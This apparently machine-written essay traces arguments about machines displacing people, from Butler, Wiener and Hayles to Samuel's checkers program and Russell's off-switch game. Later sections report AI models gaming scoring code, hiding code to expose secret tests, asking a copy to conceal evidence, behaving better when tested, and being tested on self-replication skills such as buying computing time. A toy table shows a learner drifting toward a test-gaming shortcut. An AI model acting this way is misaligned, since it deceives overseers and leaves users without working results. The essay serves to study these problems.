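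The reviewer John Durant complained in the *New Statesman* that Warwick treated computers too much like people. In one passage, Warwick suggested that the chess computer Deep Blue had let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match after showing him in the first game that it was the better player. The complaint is fair, but the argument about survival does not depend on that passage, because it requires only that machines vary, pass on their variations and differ in how long they last.

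In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He feared robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines because they might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy wanted people to give up research that led to such machines. He also doubted that a person whose mind was transferred to a computer would still be human.

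These forecasts add to the argument for machine dominance the premise that machines will be able to maintain, improve and reproduce themselves without people, and that selection will favour the machines that do. Butler's machines could become supreme without this ability because people would keep building them, but the machines could not outlast people.

### Wiener's copying apparatus

Wiener showed in *God and Golem* that machines can reproduce. He offered what mathematicians call an existence proof, a single method that works, and said it was certainly not how living things do it. For this purpose, he defined a machine as any device that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones. A copy, which he called an operative image, had to respond to every input as the original did, but it did not have to look like the original.

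The method starts with a black box, whose workings nobody knows, and a set of white boxes, which are simple circuits with known behaviour. An engineer feeds the same random electrical noise into the black box and one of the white boxes, multiplies their outputs and averages the product over time. The average measures how much of that white box's behaviour the black box contains. Noise makes a good test because it will eventually come close to any possible signal.

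Wiener chose white boxes so that the product of any two different outputs averages 0, while each output multiplied by itself averages 1. If the black box behaves like three parts white box A plus two parts white box B, then multiplying its output by A's and averaging gives 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3. The apparatus can turn a dial to 3 without anyone reading the result. After it has done this for enough white boxes, their combined output imitates the black box as closely as the equipment allows.

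The scheme shows that one machine's behaviour can pass to another even if no person understands it. The copies are slightly inaccurate, and each can serve as the original for the next, so later copies can inherit variations. Wiener had listed heredity, variation and differences in survival as the requirements for natural selection. His apparatus supplies the first two, but it gives no variant a better chance of survival than another.

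Wiener's apparatus also builds nothing. The black box imposes its pattern on parts that people have already made, in a workshop with its own electricity. Wiener admitted that no electrician's supply house sold the white boxes ready-made and that the multipliers cost more than he would have liked. He compared the white boxes to the medium of chemicals in which a gene copies itself. But a bacterium makes most of its own parts from simple chemicals, and Wiener's apparatus does nothing similar.

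Some philosophers and biochemists told Wiener that the two processes were entirely different. He replied that rejecting an analogy without proof was as dangerous as asserting one on insufficient evidence. This is a reasonable defence of comparing how patterns are copied, but it does not show that machines could support themselves. Wiener used the scheme to clarify the idea of creation and did not infer from it that machines would replace people.

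### Copying a program and building a computer

An AI system is a program, so it is much easier to copy than Wiener's black box. A copy needs the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, and a computer powerful enough to run them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models have the skills to obtain both and set up a copy without help. Its tasks include passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider.

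AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of these tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60 per cent. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble installing a copy on the new computer and keeping access to it.

The models worked in a closed environment on simplified tasks, often with imitations of outside services. AISI therefore concludes that a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate by itself, but that a model that can do them all might still fail. Outside the test, it would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If it needed four steps and managed each 60 per cent of the time, it would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time, though it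 might be able to try again. AISI thought the models it had tested were unlikely to succeed in reality and found no evidence that any had tried to replicate spontaneously. Its results cover models released up to October 2025, so they may understate what newer ones can do.

Even a model that succeeded in copying itself would be running on computers that people had built and were paying for. Wiener described a virus as a molecular parasite, and the comparison suits such a copy, which might be hard to remove but could not replace the people it depended on.

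People still run the industries that make the hardware. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. It relies on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML, whose advanced models each have about 100,000 parts. In September 2024, a hurricane halted the mines in Spruce Pine, North Carolina, that supply much of the very pure quartz chipmakers need, and people had to clear the roads and restore the power. Data centres also need power stations, which need fuel and repairs.

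Butler wrote that if humanity died out, the machines would be as badly off as people would be without animals, or worse. That is still true, since most data centres would probably shut down within days or weeks, and no machine would restart them. This dependence could end, as robots may learn one job after another. But machines cannot reproduce independently until they can do every essential job, including mining. If they could do 99 of 100 necessary jobs, they would still depend on the people who do the last one.

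People also do most of the selecting at present. Companies make more copies of the models that customers pay for and retire the others, much as breeders choose among dogs. This tends to favour usefulness over independence, but breeders can select only for what they notice. Customers may also keep a machine because replacing it has become too difficult, which is close to what Butler feared.

To spread, an AI that copied itself without permission would have to do so faster than people deleted the copies. Suppose 1,000 copies double in number every month. If people then delete 60 per cent of them each month, about 69 are left after a year. If they delete only 40 per cent, there are about 8,900. The ability to reproduce gives a machine an evolutionary advantage only if people are too slow or too divided to remove its copies.

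### Whether succession would be good

Moravec and Joy largely agreed about what machines might do, but Moravec looked forward to it. He thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children, who would work for their parents for a time and then seek their own fortunes while people would "silently fade away". The comparison makes displacement sound gentler than it might be. Parents usually die of age or illness, whereas machines might displace people by outbidding them for land and energy. Being content to leave the world to machines also does not give someone the right to decide this for others.

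Moravec could answer that nobody need be lost, because people could move into machines too. He believed that a person is a pattern that could continue in a different material. But if a surgeon scanned the brain without removing it, there would be both a patient and a program with his memories, and the program's survival would not make it much easier for the patient to face death. Replacing the brain gradually hides this difficulty, because it never leaves both a patient and a copy to compare. N. Katherine Hayles has criticised Moravec for supposing that a mind could leave its body and remain the same.

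What the successors would be like also matters. In his letter, Butler promised glorious creatures with no evil passions and no regrets, living in perpetual calm. Machines that felt nothing would also have no evil passions or regrets, but nobody would be left to enjoy whatever they achieved. If the machines had rich lives and cared for one another, their existence might be very good, though humanity's disappearance could still be a terrible loss. Selection for copying does not ensure such lives. Rats that eat all the ground-nesting birds on an island have won a competition, but few people would say that the island is better for it.

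Moravec also argued that people had little choice, since a society that refused to develop such machines would fall behind societies that did. Joy thought that nations could agree to hold back, as they had done with biological weapons. Good's later notes support Moravec on competitive pressure, but Good didn't think that being unavoidable made the result any more welcome.

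## The posthumanist view that human autonomy was always partial

N. Katherine Hayles denies that people ever ran the world in the way Butler and Moravec assumed when they imagined machines taking over. Her book *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) made posthumanism widely known, and its title is in the past tense because she thinks the change has already happened. In her account humanity survives, but "a certain conception of the human" has ended. That conception fitted, at best, the few people with enough wealth, power and leisure to think of themselves as autonomous.

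Hayles takes her description of this liberal subject from the Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson. In this view, which Macpherson traced to seventeenth-century England, a person owns himself and his abilities, owes society nothing for them, and is free when he does not depend on the wills of others. To be free in this sense, he must tell his own will from everyone else's, and Hayles argues that nobody can do this in advance. A man may want a cigarette because of nicotine, his friends or an advertisement he saw at fourteen, and it is hard to separate his own will from these influences.

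### How information lost its body

Hayles tells three connected stories about the making of the cyborg, the passing of the liberal subject, and how information "lost its body". In *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, Murphy explains that information "lost its body" as people came to see it as separate from the material that carries it.

In 1948, the mathematician Claude Shannon made it easier to treat information as separate from its material when he measured it by the range of messages a sender could have chosen. A choice among eight equally likely messages carries three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one of eight. It carries three bits whether the message travels by telegraph, smoke signal or nerve, so Shannon left the material out of his measure. Hayles objects to people who then assumed that information could pass from one material to another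 without changing.

She divides the history of cybernetics into three overlapping phases. From about 1945 to 1960, the central idea was homeostasis, a system's ability to keep itself stable, as a body does with its temperature. From about 1960 to 1980, it was reflexivity, which includes the observer in the system being observed. Since about 1980, it has been virtuality. Her main example of this third phase is artificial life, a field in which some researchers regarded self-copying, mutating computer programs as alive.

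Hayles begins the book with Moravec's plan to move minds into computers, which assumes that information can be separated from the body. She asks how consciousness could stay the same in an entirely different medium, as if the body had contributed nothing to it. She also thinks Moravec is less radical than he seems, because he keeps the idea of an individual who owns himself and only adds immortality.

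Hayles's argument against him has a gap. Information always needs some material, but that does not mean a mind needs the material it started in. A song needs a medium such as air, vinyl or a computer chip, but it is the same song in each. To rule out the transfer, Hayles must also show that the human body shapes thought so thoroughly that a program without one would think differently. This is plausible for hunger and fear, but less so for arithmetic.

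### The blind man's cane and the cyborg

In *Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled*, her chapter on Wiener, Hayles (1999) recalls that Gregory Bateson used to ask his graduate students whether a blind man's cane is part of him. Most thought that a person ends at the skin.

In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), Bateson argued that whether a blind man's cane counts as part of him depends on what one wants to explain. The man feels the kerb through the cane, moves the cane with his hand, and steps accordingly. An explanation of how he walks must include this whole circuit, and a boundary drawn at his skin would cut through it. When he sits down to lunch, the cane no longer matters. Bateson's position is more careful than the claim that people have no boundaries, because it allows the boundary to change with the question.

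Hayles extends the example to a hearing aid, a voice synthesiser and a helmet that lets a fighter pilot fire by speaking. She admits the list is "meant to be seductive", because it slips from devices that make up for a deficiency to one that adds a new power. She thinks that once people accept that step, it is hard to say where they should stop.

The word "cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism", comes from an article on space travel that Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline published in 1960. They proposed adapting the astronaut's body to space instead of enclosing him in an imitation of the Earth. Their working example was a rat with a small pump under its skin that released a drug at a steady rate. They feared that a man who had to keep adjusting equipment to stay alive would become a slave to the machine. Hong quotes their hope that a cyborg would be free "to explore, to create, to think,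 and to feel".

The astronaut would gain this freedom by leaving more of his body to automatic regulation, as everyone already does with the heartbeat. But Clynes and Kline also considered an astronaut who becomes psychotic and refuses his medicine. They suggested that a crewmate, or someone on Earth, should be able to release the drug by remote control, so another person would be operating a pump that was still part of him.

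In "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" (1985), Donna Haraway made the cyborg a figure for feminist politics. She argued that the lines between human and animal, organism and machine, and the physical and the non-physical had become unreliable, and she took pleasure in their confusion because people had used such lines to rank one another. But she did not think every way of joining people to machines was equally good for the people. She called the cyborg the illegitimate offspring of militarism and capitalism, hoped it would be unfaithful to its parents, and warned that a cyborg world might mean a final grid of control over the planet. She also wrote about the women who assembled electronics in Asian factories, who were as closely coupled to machines as any fighter pilot.

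### Wiener in front of the mirror

Hayles pictures Wiener holding up a mirror in which people can see themselves as control devices, then recoiling in horror when he sees his own reflection. She finds this historically ironic because the liberal subject that cybernetics threatened was itself partly modelled on machinery like Wiener's. According to the historian Otto Mayr, whose work she uses, Europeans of the eighteenth century came to admire self-regulating machines, markets and governments, and began to picture the citizen as self-regulating too.

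In her account, Wiener used analogy to erase the distinction between person and machine. He defended this method in a 1950 manuscript, "The Nature of Analogy", arguing that language, perception and mathematics all convey patterns and never the inner nature of things. If patterns are all that anyone can know, a person and a machine with the same pattern of behaviour belong in the same category. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he called people "whirlpools in a river of ever-flowing water", because the flesh is always being replaced and only the pattern lasts.

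Hayles answers that the likeness between organisms and machines depends on the observer's viewpoint. She thinks the 1943 paper about purpose could hardly have found a difference in kind between them, because its method set aside their internal workings. Her best evidence is a case from Taylor's criticism of that paper, in which a submarine follows a boat because a cable connects them. The submarine turns when the boat turns, as a homing torpedo would. To tell the submarine from the torpedo, Wiener and Rosenblueth had to discuss how each one worked, which their method was meant to avoid. Seeing whether an object follows a moving target is therefore not always a sufficient test of purpose, because an observer may also need to check whether a cable connects the two.

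Having grouped people and machines together, Wiener tried to protect human freedom by dividing machines into good and bad. Hayles connects this division with Wiener's view that the universe is running down from order into sameness. He thought of communication as a game against noise, which a player who only repeats himself is bound to lose. A good machine is flexible and adjusts to what happens, so it can be an ally to people, while a bad machine is rigid and, at worst, absorbs people and takes away their flexibility. For Hayles, Wiener expressed this fear most clearly in his sentence about organisations that use people as cogs, levers and rods.

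Hayles finds the same retreat in the last chapter of the 1948 edition of *Cybernetics*. Wiener notes that the scents insects use to attract mates act between bodies much as hormones act within one. This suggests that an individual is only a membrane through which messages pass, but he declines "to pronounce an opinion on this matter". Soon afterwards he advises against applying cybernetics to the social sciences. Hayles interprets both refusals as a partly erotic anxiety that the self might dissolve. She concludes that he could not keep his science within liberal assumptions, and that the old link between liberalism and self-regulation was largely broken by the 1980s.

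### What Wiener's text supports

Wiener's whirlpool metaphor supports Hayles's argument, as do his belief that one could in principle send a person by telegraph and his insistence in *Cybernetics* that information is neither matter nor energy.

Mathieu Triclot gives a different account in *Cybernetics for the 21st Century*, though he does not present it as a reply to her. He argues that the first cyberneticians thought of information as a physical signal, inseparable from the arrangement of matter that forms it. His main evidence is a discussion at the seventh Macy Conference in March 1950, one of a series of meetings in which the field took shape. Bateson asked the group to clarify its use of the words "digital" and "analogical". John von Neumann replied that components called digital are really continuous, but that small changes in the input hardly affect their behavior. Wiener largely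 agreed, though he thought both descriptions were simplifications and that people should use whichever was easier in a given case. Triclot adds, following Andrew Pickering, that the early cyberneticians designed machines to act in the world more than to manipulate symbols.

These readings conflict less than they seem to. Wiener could consistently hold that all information is physical and that a person's pattern might move to new matter, just as a whirlpool needs water but no particular water. Hayles is right that Wiener gave too little weight to the particular body, but "disembodied" is too strong a word for his view of information.

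Her contrast between good flexible machines and bad rigid ones fits Wiener less well, since the learning machines he came to fear most were flexible. The sentence about cogs concerns organisations, and he had objected that these lacked a return path from the people at the bottom. An organisation can lack such a path regardless of where a person's boundaries lie. Triclot accordingly reads Wiener's protest as political, directed at rulers and employers who reduce what people are allowed to do.

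Triclot and Hayles also disagree about why Wiener kept cybernetics out of the social sciences. Triclot thinks Wiener meant the reasons he gave, which were that social statistics cover periods that are too short and that investigators partly create what they observe, so much of history must be left to historians. These are good reasons, and they explain his advice without any hidden fear. Hayles's other example, Wiener's remark about hormones, is weak evidence of anxiety, because a mathematician has ordinary reasons not to make claims about insect glands.

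She is also unfair to say that Wiener's only remedy for mass unemployment was the platitude that machines must not take over. He had gone to the unions, and Triclot notes that Wiener urged the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, to train people for skilled technical work. These proposals were modest, but they show that he wanted people to stay involved with machines, on better terms.

### Putting the observer into the system

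Wiener treated the observer's influence as a reason not to extend cybernetics to society. The physicist Heinz von Foerster made that influence a subject of study, which became known as second-order cybernetics. Hong dates this work from the late 1950s, while Hayles, in a chapter of *Cybernetics for the 21st Century*, emphasises von Foerster's 1981 book *Observing Systems*. Its title is a pun, since a person who observes a system is also a system that someone can observe.

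On this view, control is circular. A thermostat controls a heater, but the temperature of the room also controls the thermostat, and an observer chooses which of them to call the controller. A person can also turn the dial to change the thermostat's set temperature, which the room cannot do, so being part of the circle does not give everyone equal control.

Second-order cybernetics raises a more serious difficulty for the supervisor who watches a machine from outside. An official who checks a program's loan decisions may, after five years of reading its scores, come to judge applicants much as the program does. Her approval is then no longer an independent check. She still has the authority and time to overrule the program, but she has lost the separate standard she needs for deciding whether to do so.

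The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela extended the idea of circularity with autopoiesis, or self-making, in which a living thing produces the parts that in turn produce it. They held that the outside world can trigger changes in an organism but cannot pass information into it. Maturana had helped show that a frog's eye processes a great deal before it sends anything to the brain. Hayles thinks they drew the wrong conclusion from such work, because the eye transforms information rather than blocking it. They also equated cognition with life, which excluded computers.

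Hayles brings computers back in by defining cognition as interpreting information "in contexts that connect it with meaning". In her view, computers do this, as do all organisms. "Cognitive assemblage" is her term for a group of people, other organisms and computers through which meanings circulate. A mountain is not an actor in such a group, because it interprets nothing and cannot care that it erodes.

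Hayles uses the term technosymbiosis for a partnership that benefits both people and machines. She models it on the biologist Lynn Margulis's account of how complex cells arose. One microbe swallowed another but failed to digest it, and the swallowed microbe's descendants became the mitochondria that supply such cells with energy. The example is less comforting than Hayles suggests, because human mitochondria keep only 37 genes and cannot live outside the cell. Their lineage has flourished but lost its independence, and people who worry about machine dominance might reasonably ask whether humans will resemble the host or the microbe it swallowed.

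In *Bacteria to AI*, Hayles (2025) builds these ideas into an "integrated cognitive framework" that includes humans, other living things and some computational media. She blames much of the planet's ecological trouble on the belief that humans are separate from everything else and superior to it. But the case for the framework also depends on humans being the only species that can act on a global scale to prevent a collapse. That gives people a special responsibility, which they can meet only if they can change the course of events.

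The book also discusses futures in which machines no longer take orders. In *N. Katherine Hayles's Bacteria to AI*, Hayles (2025) describes comparing the views of Margulis and her son Dorion Sagan with those of the environmental scientist James Lovelock. Margulis and Sagan thought machines had a less bleak future than people. Lovelock expected machines that had written their own code to be free of human commands but eager for human help in keeping the Earth cool. Overheating would give such machines a reason to cool the planet, but they would have reason to keep people only while people were useful.

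### Hui's warning about systems that include everything

The philosopher Yuk Hui, who edited *Cybernetics for the 21st Century*, accepts that cybernetics has undermined the opposition between organism and machine, but he doubts this makes anyone freer. Critics of modern technology have long blamed dualism, the habit of setting mind against body or culture against nature. Hui suggests the danger may now come from "a non-dualistic totalizing power" in the technology itself.

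Hui illustrates the change with the Guimbal turbine, a generator immersed in a river, which the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon admired. A faster current drives the turbine harder and produces more heat, but it also carries the heat away faster. The river becomes a working part of the machine. Simondon saw this as a partnership between nature and technology. Hui points out that digital systems can bring people into the machinery in a similar way. Earlier governments mostly managed populations through general laws. Networks can now collect data about how each person relates to their surroundings and adjust those surroundings in response. He thinks this way of governing became dominant during the coronavirus pandemic.

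Hui's point weakens the hope that dissolving boundaries will bring liberation, since a system can include people thoroughly and still give them no say. He calls for many local ways of thinking about technology instead of one universal method. This might prevent a single system from absorbing everyone, but a local system can be oppressive too, and his proposal does not settle who inside it could change the rules.

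### Whether there was any control to lose

Near the end of *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles writes that conscious agency was never in control. She argues that mastery by an autonomous will is a story people tell themselves to explain results that come from a much larger process, which includes the body, tools and other people. If she is right, the usual fear of machines rests on the mistaken assumption that people had full control of their lives to begin with.

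Human autonomy was always partial, but people can still lose some of it, just as someone who has never been in perfect health can still fall ill. A woman enslaved in Virginia in 1860 and free in 1870 depended on other people in both years, and her past had shaped her will in both, but she had far more control over her life in 1870. People whom the liberal conception left out have usually known better than anyone the difference between having more control and having less.

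Suppose a car steers by taking a weighted average of the driver's input and its computer's. A child runs into the road, and the car must turn at least 5 degrees to miss the child. The driver steers 10 degrees to the side, while the computer steers straight ahead. If the driver's input counts for 60 per cent, the car turns 6 degrees and misses the child. If it counts for 20 per cent, the car turns 2 degrees and hits the child. Agency is shared in both cases, so calling it shared leaves out how much control the driver has, which determines whether the child is hit.

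A posthumanist can reply with a case in which the driver is looking at his phone. He steers straight ahead while the computer signals a 10-degree turn. If his input counts for 60 per cent, the car turns 4 degrees and hits the child, but if it counts for 20 per cent, the car turns 8 degrees and misses her. A larger human share is therefore not always better. The child's safety depends on how the whole arrangement of driver, computer, brakes and road responds to her. Hayles similarly argues that human abilities depend on their connections to other things. A blind man who throws away his cane becomes more self-contained but has less control over where he goes.

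In a 1971 essay, Bateson described an alcoholic whose belief in full control is itself harmful. The man relies on willpower to resist drinking. Each success convinces him that he is strong, so one drink seems safe, and then a second. Alcoholics Anonymous asks him to begin by admitting that he is powerless over alcohol. If this works, he gives up a false idea of self-mastery and gains more control over his life. The test of success, however, is whether he stays sober, which is a matter of degree.

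The reply succeeds against anyone who wants to keep people in charge by cutting their ties to machines. It does not answer the objection about effective control, because the computer that saves the child must already have the right goal. If its goal is to keep the car on schedule, somebody has to notice and be able to change it. Hayles's distinction between organisms, which care whether they survive, and processes that have no stake in what happens helps identify who that should be, though she also counts computers as actors because people design them with goals. A scheduling program has a goal in this sense, but the child is the one who gets hurt. The child and her parents have a claim to get the program corrected because they bear the result, and they do not first have to prove that they were ever autonomous.

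## Do machines keep to the purposes people give them?

Wiener's argument depends on machines sometimes acting against their makers' wishes. His main example, Samuel's checkers program, is an odd one because it did what Samuel wanted, which was to win at checkers. But Samuel described the program so fully that readers can see which part held the goal and whether learning could change that part.

### How the checkers program learned

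Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of playing time to play better checkers than its programmer. Wiener soon afterwards gave 10 to 20 hours, without citing a source. They may have counted different things. In one of Samuel's tests the program played 28 games averaging 68 moves, which would take about 16 hours at the 30 seconds per move he usually allowed, so both figures are believable.

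The program usually looked at least three moves ahead, and further if a capture was pending. It scored each position it reached with a weighted sum of several terms. One term was the piece advantage, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces. Others included mobility and control of the centre. The program then worked backwards, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's, and made the move with the best resulting score.

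The program learned by changing the weights. Samuel had it play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha kept its score for each position and compared it with the score it calculated a move later, after looking ahead again. If the later score was higher, Alpha treated the earlier one as too low, giving more weight to the terms that had favoured the position and less to those that had counted against it. Alpha used 16 of these terms at a time and replaced the least useful with others from a reserve of 22. Beta kept the same weights throughout a game and adopted Alpha's if Alpha won. When Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it out of a dead end.

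This was a feedback loop, and in early versions it was unstable. Alpha compared scores that it had calculated with different weights, and the weights swung back and forth. Samuel likened this to the instability that long delays cause in an electrical circuit. Weak opponents also distorted the program's learning, because their blunders raised its score and it attributed the rise to its own judgement. Samuel dealt with this by making the program change its weights less after a rise than after a fall.

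After 28 games, people who played against Samuel's checkers program called it a better-than-average player. It still could not win an endgame with two kings against one in a double corner, and Wiener also noticed this clumsiness. In a sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel admitted that a much improved version still could not outplay checker masters. The program could therefore outplay its author without being able to outplay masters.

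Learning never changed Alpha's piece-advantage term, which the program calculated separately. Samuel called the term's sign "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". If he had reversed the sign, the program would have tried to lose its pieces, and with practice it could only have learned to play "a better and better give-away game". Learning made the program better at the task Samuel had given it, but the program could not change that task.

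So the program surprised its maker but still served his purpose. Wiener was right that it showed originality, but it was original only in the means it used. Similarly, a chess teacher who loses to her pupil has not lost control of him in any worrying sense, since he is doing what she taught him to do.

### Ashby's answer to the designer

W. Ross Ashby had asked the general question in a 1952 article, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* According to the editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter in a collection of Ashby's papers, the article bears on an old argument for the existence of God, which assumes that no machine can show more design than its designer put into it. Ashby argued that a machine can show more design if it uses information from its own experience, because its surroundings have then helped to design it.

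Ashby's "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956) describes a mechanism that needs a source of variation and something that selects. Variation is easy to produce. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if someone reads their turns to left and right as a code, spell out a particular short equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. Selecting the right answer is harder, but a person can delegate most of the selection. Someone who chooses between two plumbers makes a selection of one bit. If his secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, his one-bit choice has led to a selection of 15.6 bits.

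Ashby had built the homeostat, which worked this way. It had four connected units, each with a needle. Whenever the needles would not settle at the centre, it tried new settings from a random collection of about 300,000 until they did. Ashby had not foreseen which settings would work. Samuel's maxim that nothing comes out of a machine unless somebody put it in hardly applies to this device, because the solution came from random numbers and a test.

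But Ashby did supply the test. He had decided that the needles should rest at the centre, so the homeostat, like Alpha, could outdo its designer only at the task he had set. He hoped that larger machines would solve social problems in the same way. People might, for example, ask for an organisation of society that stayed stable with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week and an income of more than £500 a year for every family. The machine would reject one arrangement after another until it found one that met these conditions.

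Ashby's machine could satisfy the conditions people stated without giving them what they want. A country that put the unemployed in labour camps and paid their families £501 would meet the conditions. So might a country whose police had stopped recording assaults, because the machine comes to rest when the information it receives indicates that the conditions hold, whether or not they do. Ashby wanted it to search more widely than any person could, and a wide search is more likely to find arrangements like these.

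### How a learner comes to satisfy the score

Wiener called a badly chosen purpose "a colorful imitation" of the one people really want. He imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. Maximizing the number of bottles serves the owner's purpose well as long as the bottles sell.

Samuel had met a small case of this in practice. One version of his program stored positions it had seen, together with their scores. Nearly every position with two kings against one is a winning one, so when the program looked ahead, every move led to a win and the scores did not favor the move that finished the game. The program could keep moving its pieces around the board without finishing. Samuel fixed this by reducing the score slightly for each move of delay, and he reported that several early attempts at learning had failed for lack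 of such a "sense of direction".

Alpha learned by making its present score agree with the score it would calculate some moves later. Samuel pointed out in a footnote that a program could do something worse, which was to achieve perfect agreement by counting the squares on the board, since that number never changes, and learn nothing about checkers. Only the piece advantage, which he had forced Alpha to include, prevented this.

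Today's chatbots learn from a score too. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as a control loop in which human feedback is the signal and the learning algorithm is the controller. Engineers first train a language model on text. They then use people's judgements of its answers to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer. Finally, the learning algorithm adjusts the language model to earn a higher reward. The control-loop description is fair as an outline, but during the last step the signal normally comes from the reward model, and no person reads most of the answers. The loop therefore moves the answers toward whatever the reward model scores highly. In programming tasks, automatic tests often supply the score instead.

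Suppose a learner repairs software and its score is the number of tests, out of 10, that the repaired program passes. It can make a genuine repair, which passes 8 tests and works for 8 customers in 10. Or it can use a shortcut that recognises the 10 tests and prints the expected answers, which passes all of them but works for no customers. At first the learner uses the shortcut 10 per cent of the time. After each round, it multiplies its probability of using each method by that method's score, then rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 100 per cent.

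| Rounds of learning | Use of the shortcut | Average tests passed, out of 10 | Average customers served, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 51% | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 91% | 9.8 | 0.8 |

The score rises throughout, so a manager who watches only the score sees steady progress. If the learner had never found the shortcut, its use would have stayed at zero. The manager could add tests that the learner has not seen, which helps until the learner gets access to them.

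### What tests of recent models have found

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, the non-profit research group METR reported that it caught OpenAI's model o3 cheating in 0.7 per cent of attempts at a broad set of software tasks and 30 per cent of attempts at a set of AI research tasks. METR thought the rates differed mainly because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. In one of these tasks, o3 had to write a fast program, but it instead found the answer that the scoring code had already computed and returned that. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the user had intended this sort of conduct, and it answered no every time.

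That last result bears on Pinker's claim that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what people mean. The model apparently did understand what people meant, and cheated anyway. But METR found no cheating in more than 99% of attempts at the broader tasks, so cheating was far from constant and depended heavily on how easily the model could get at the score.

A year later, cheating made it hard even to say how capable a model was. METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts, not how long the model can run. The estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated.

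| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; the estimate is far outside the range METR trusts |

METR does not regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement. The middle one is so vague because excluding the cheating left no data for several of the long tasks. The model must therefore have cheated in every otherwise usable attempt at those tasks. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

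Wiener's idea of literal-mindedness covers only part of this. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment, and also when it uses a strategy that the task disallows. A model that exploits a bug may be following its instructions literally, though not as they were meant, but one that uses a disallowed strategy is breaking them. The most likely explanation is that such a model has two goals, one from the user's message and one that its training rewarded, and sometimes follows the second over the first. Samuel's program had only one place for a goal, so he could have checked what that goal was by looking up the sign of one term.

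METR's tests have limits as evidence. METR says the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in ordinary use. METR was also mainly measuring ability, and OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But there is also evidence beyond laboratory tasks, since in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation.

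There is also evidence that developers can correct this kind of conduct. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained o3 to reason about written principles against such behaviour before it acted. In test situations unlike those used in training, its rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

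The drop may overstate how well the method works, however. Schoen and colleagues found that models behave better when they think they are being tested, and the training made o3 more likely to remark on this. METR also worries that a low rate of observed misconduct could be misleading. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct partly reassuring because it was so overt, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It added that it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In one incident that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

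Wiener's first premise therefore holds for some current systems, in the modest form he needed. They sometimes depart from their makers' purposes, mostly by pursuing a score, and training can make this rarer.

### A machine that is unsure of its goal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the mistake comes earlier, when engineers give a machine a fixed goal that it treats as certain. He proposes that a machine should aim at whatever people want, remain uncertain what that is, and learn about it from what they do. If a person reaches for the off switch, such a machine can take her action as evidence of what she wants. A machine with a fixed goal would treat her only as an obstacle, because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

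Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2016) turned this proposal into a small mathematical model in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action worth some amount *U* to a person. It does not know *U* but has beliefs about how likely each value is. It can act at once without consulting her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot counts only what the outcome is worth to her.

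Suppose that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If it waits, and she knows which case she is in, she permits the good action and vetoes the bad one, which gives

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does better by 4 if it leaves the switch alone, even though nobody programmed it to value the switch. The person's veto is useful to the robot because it carries information about *U* that the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is fully rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

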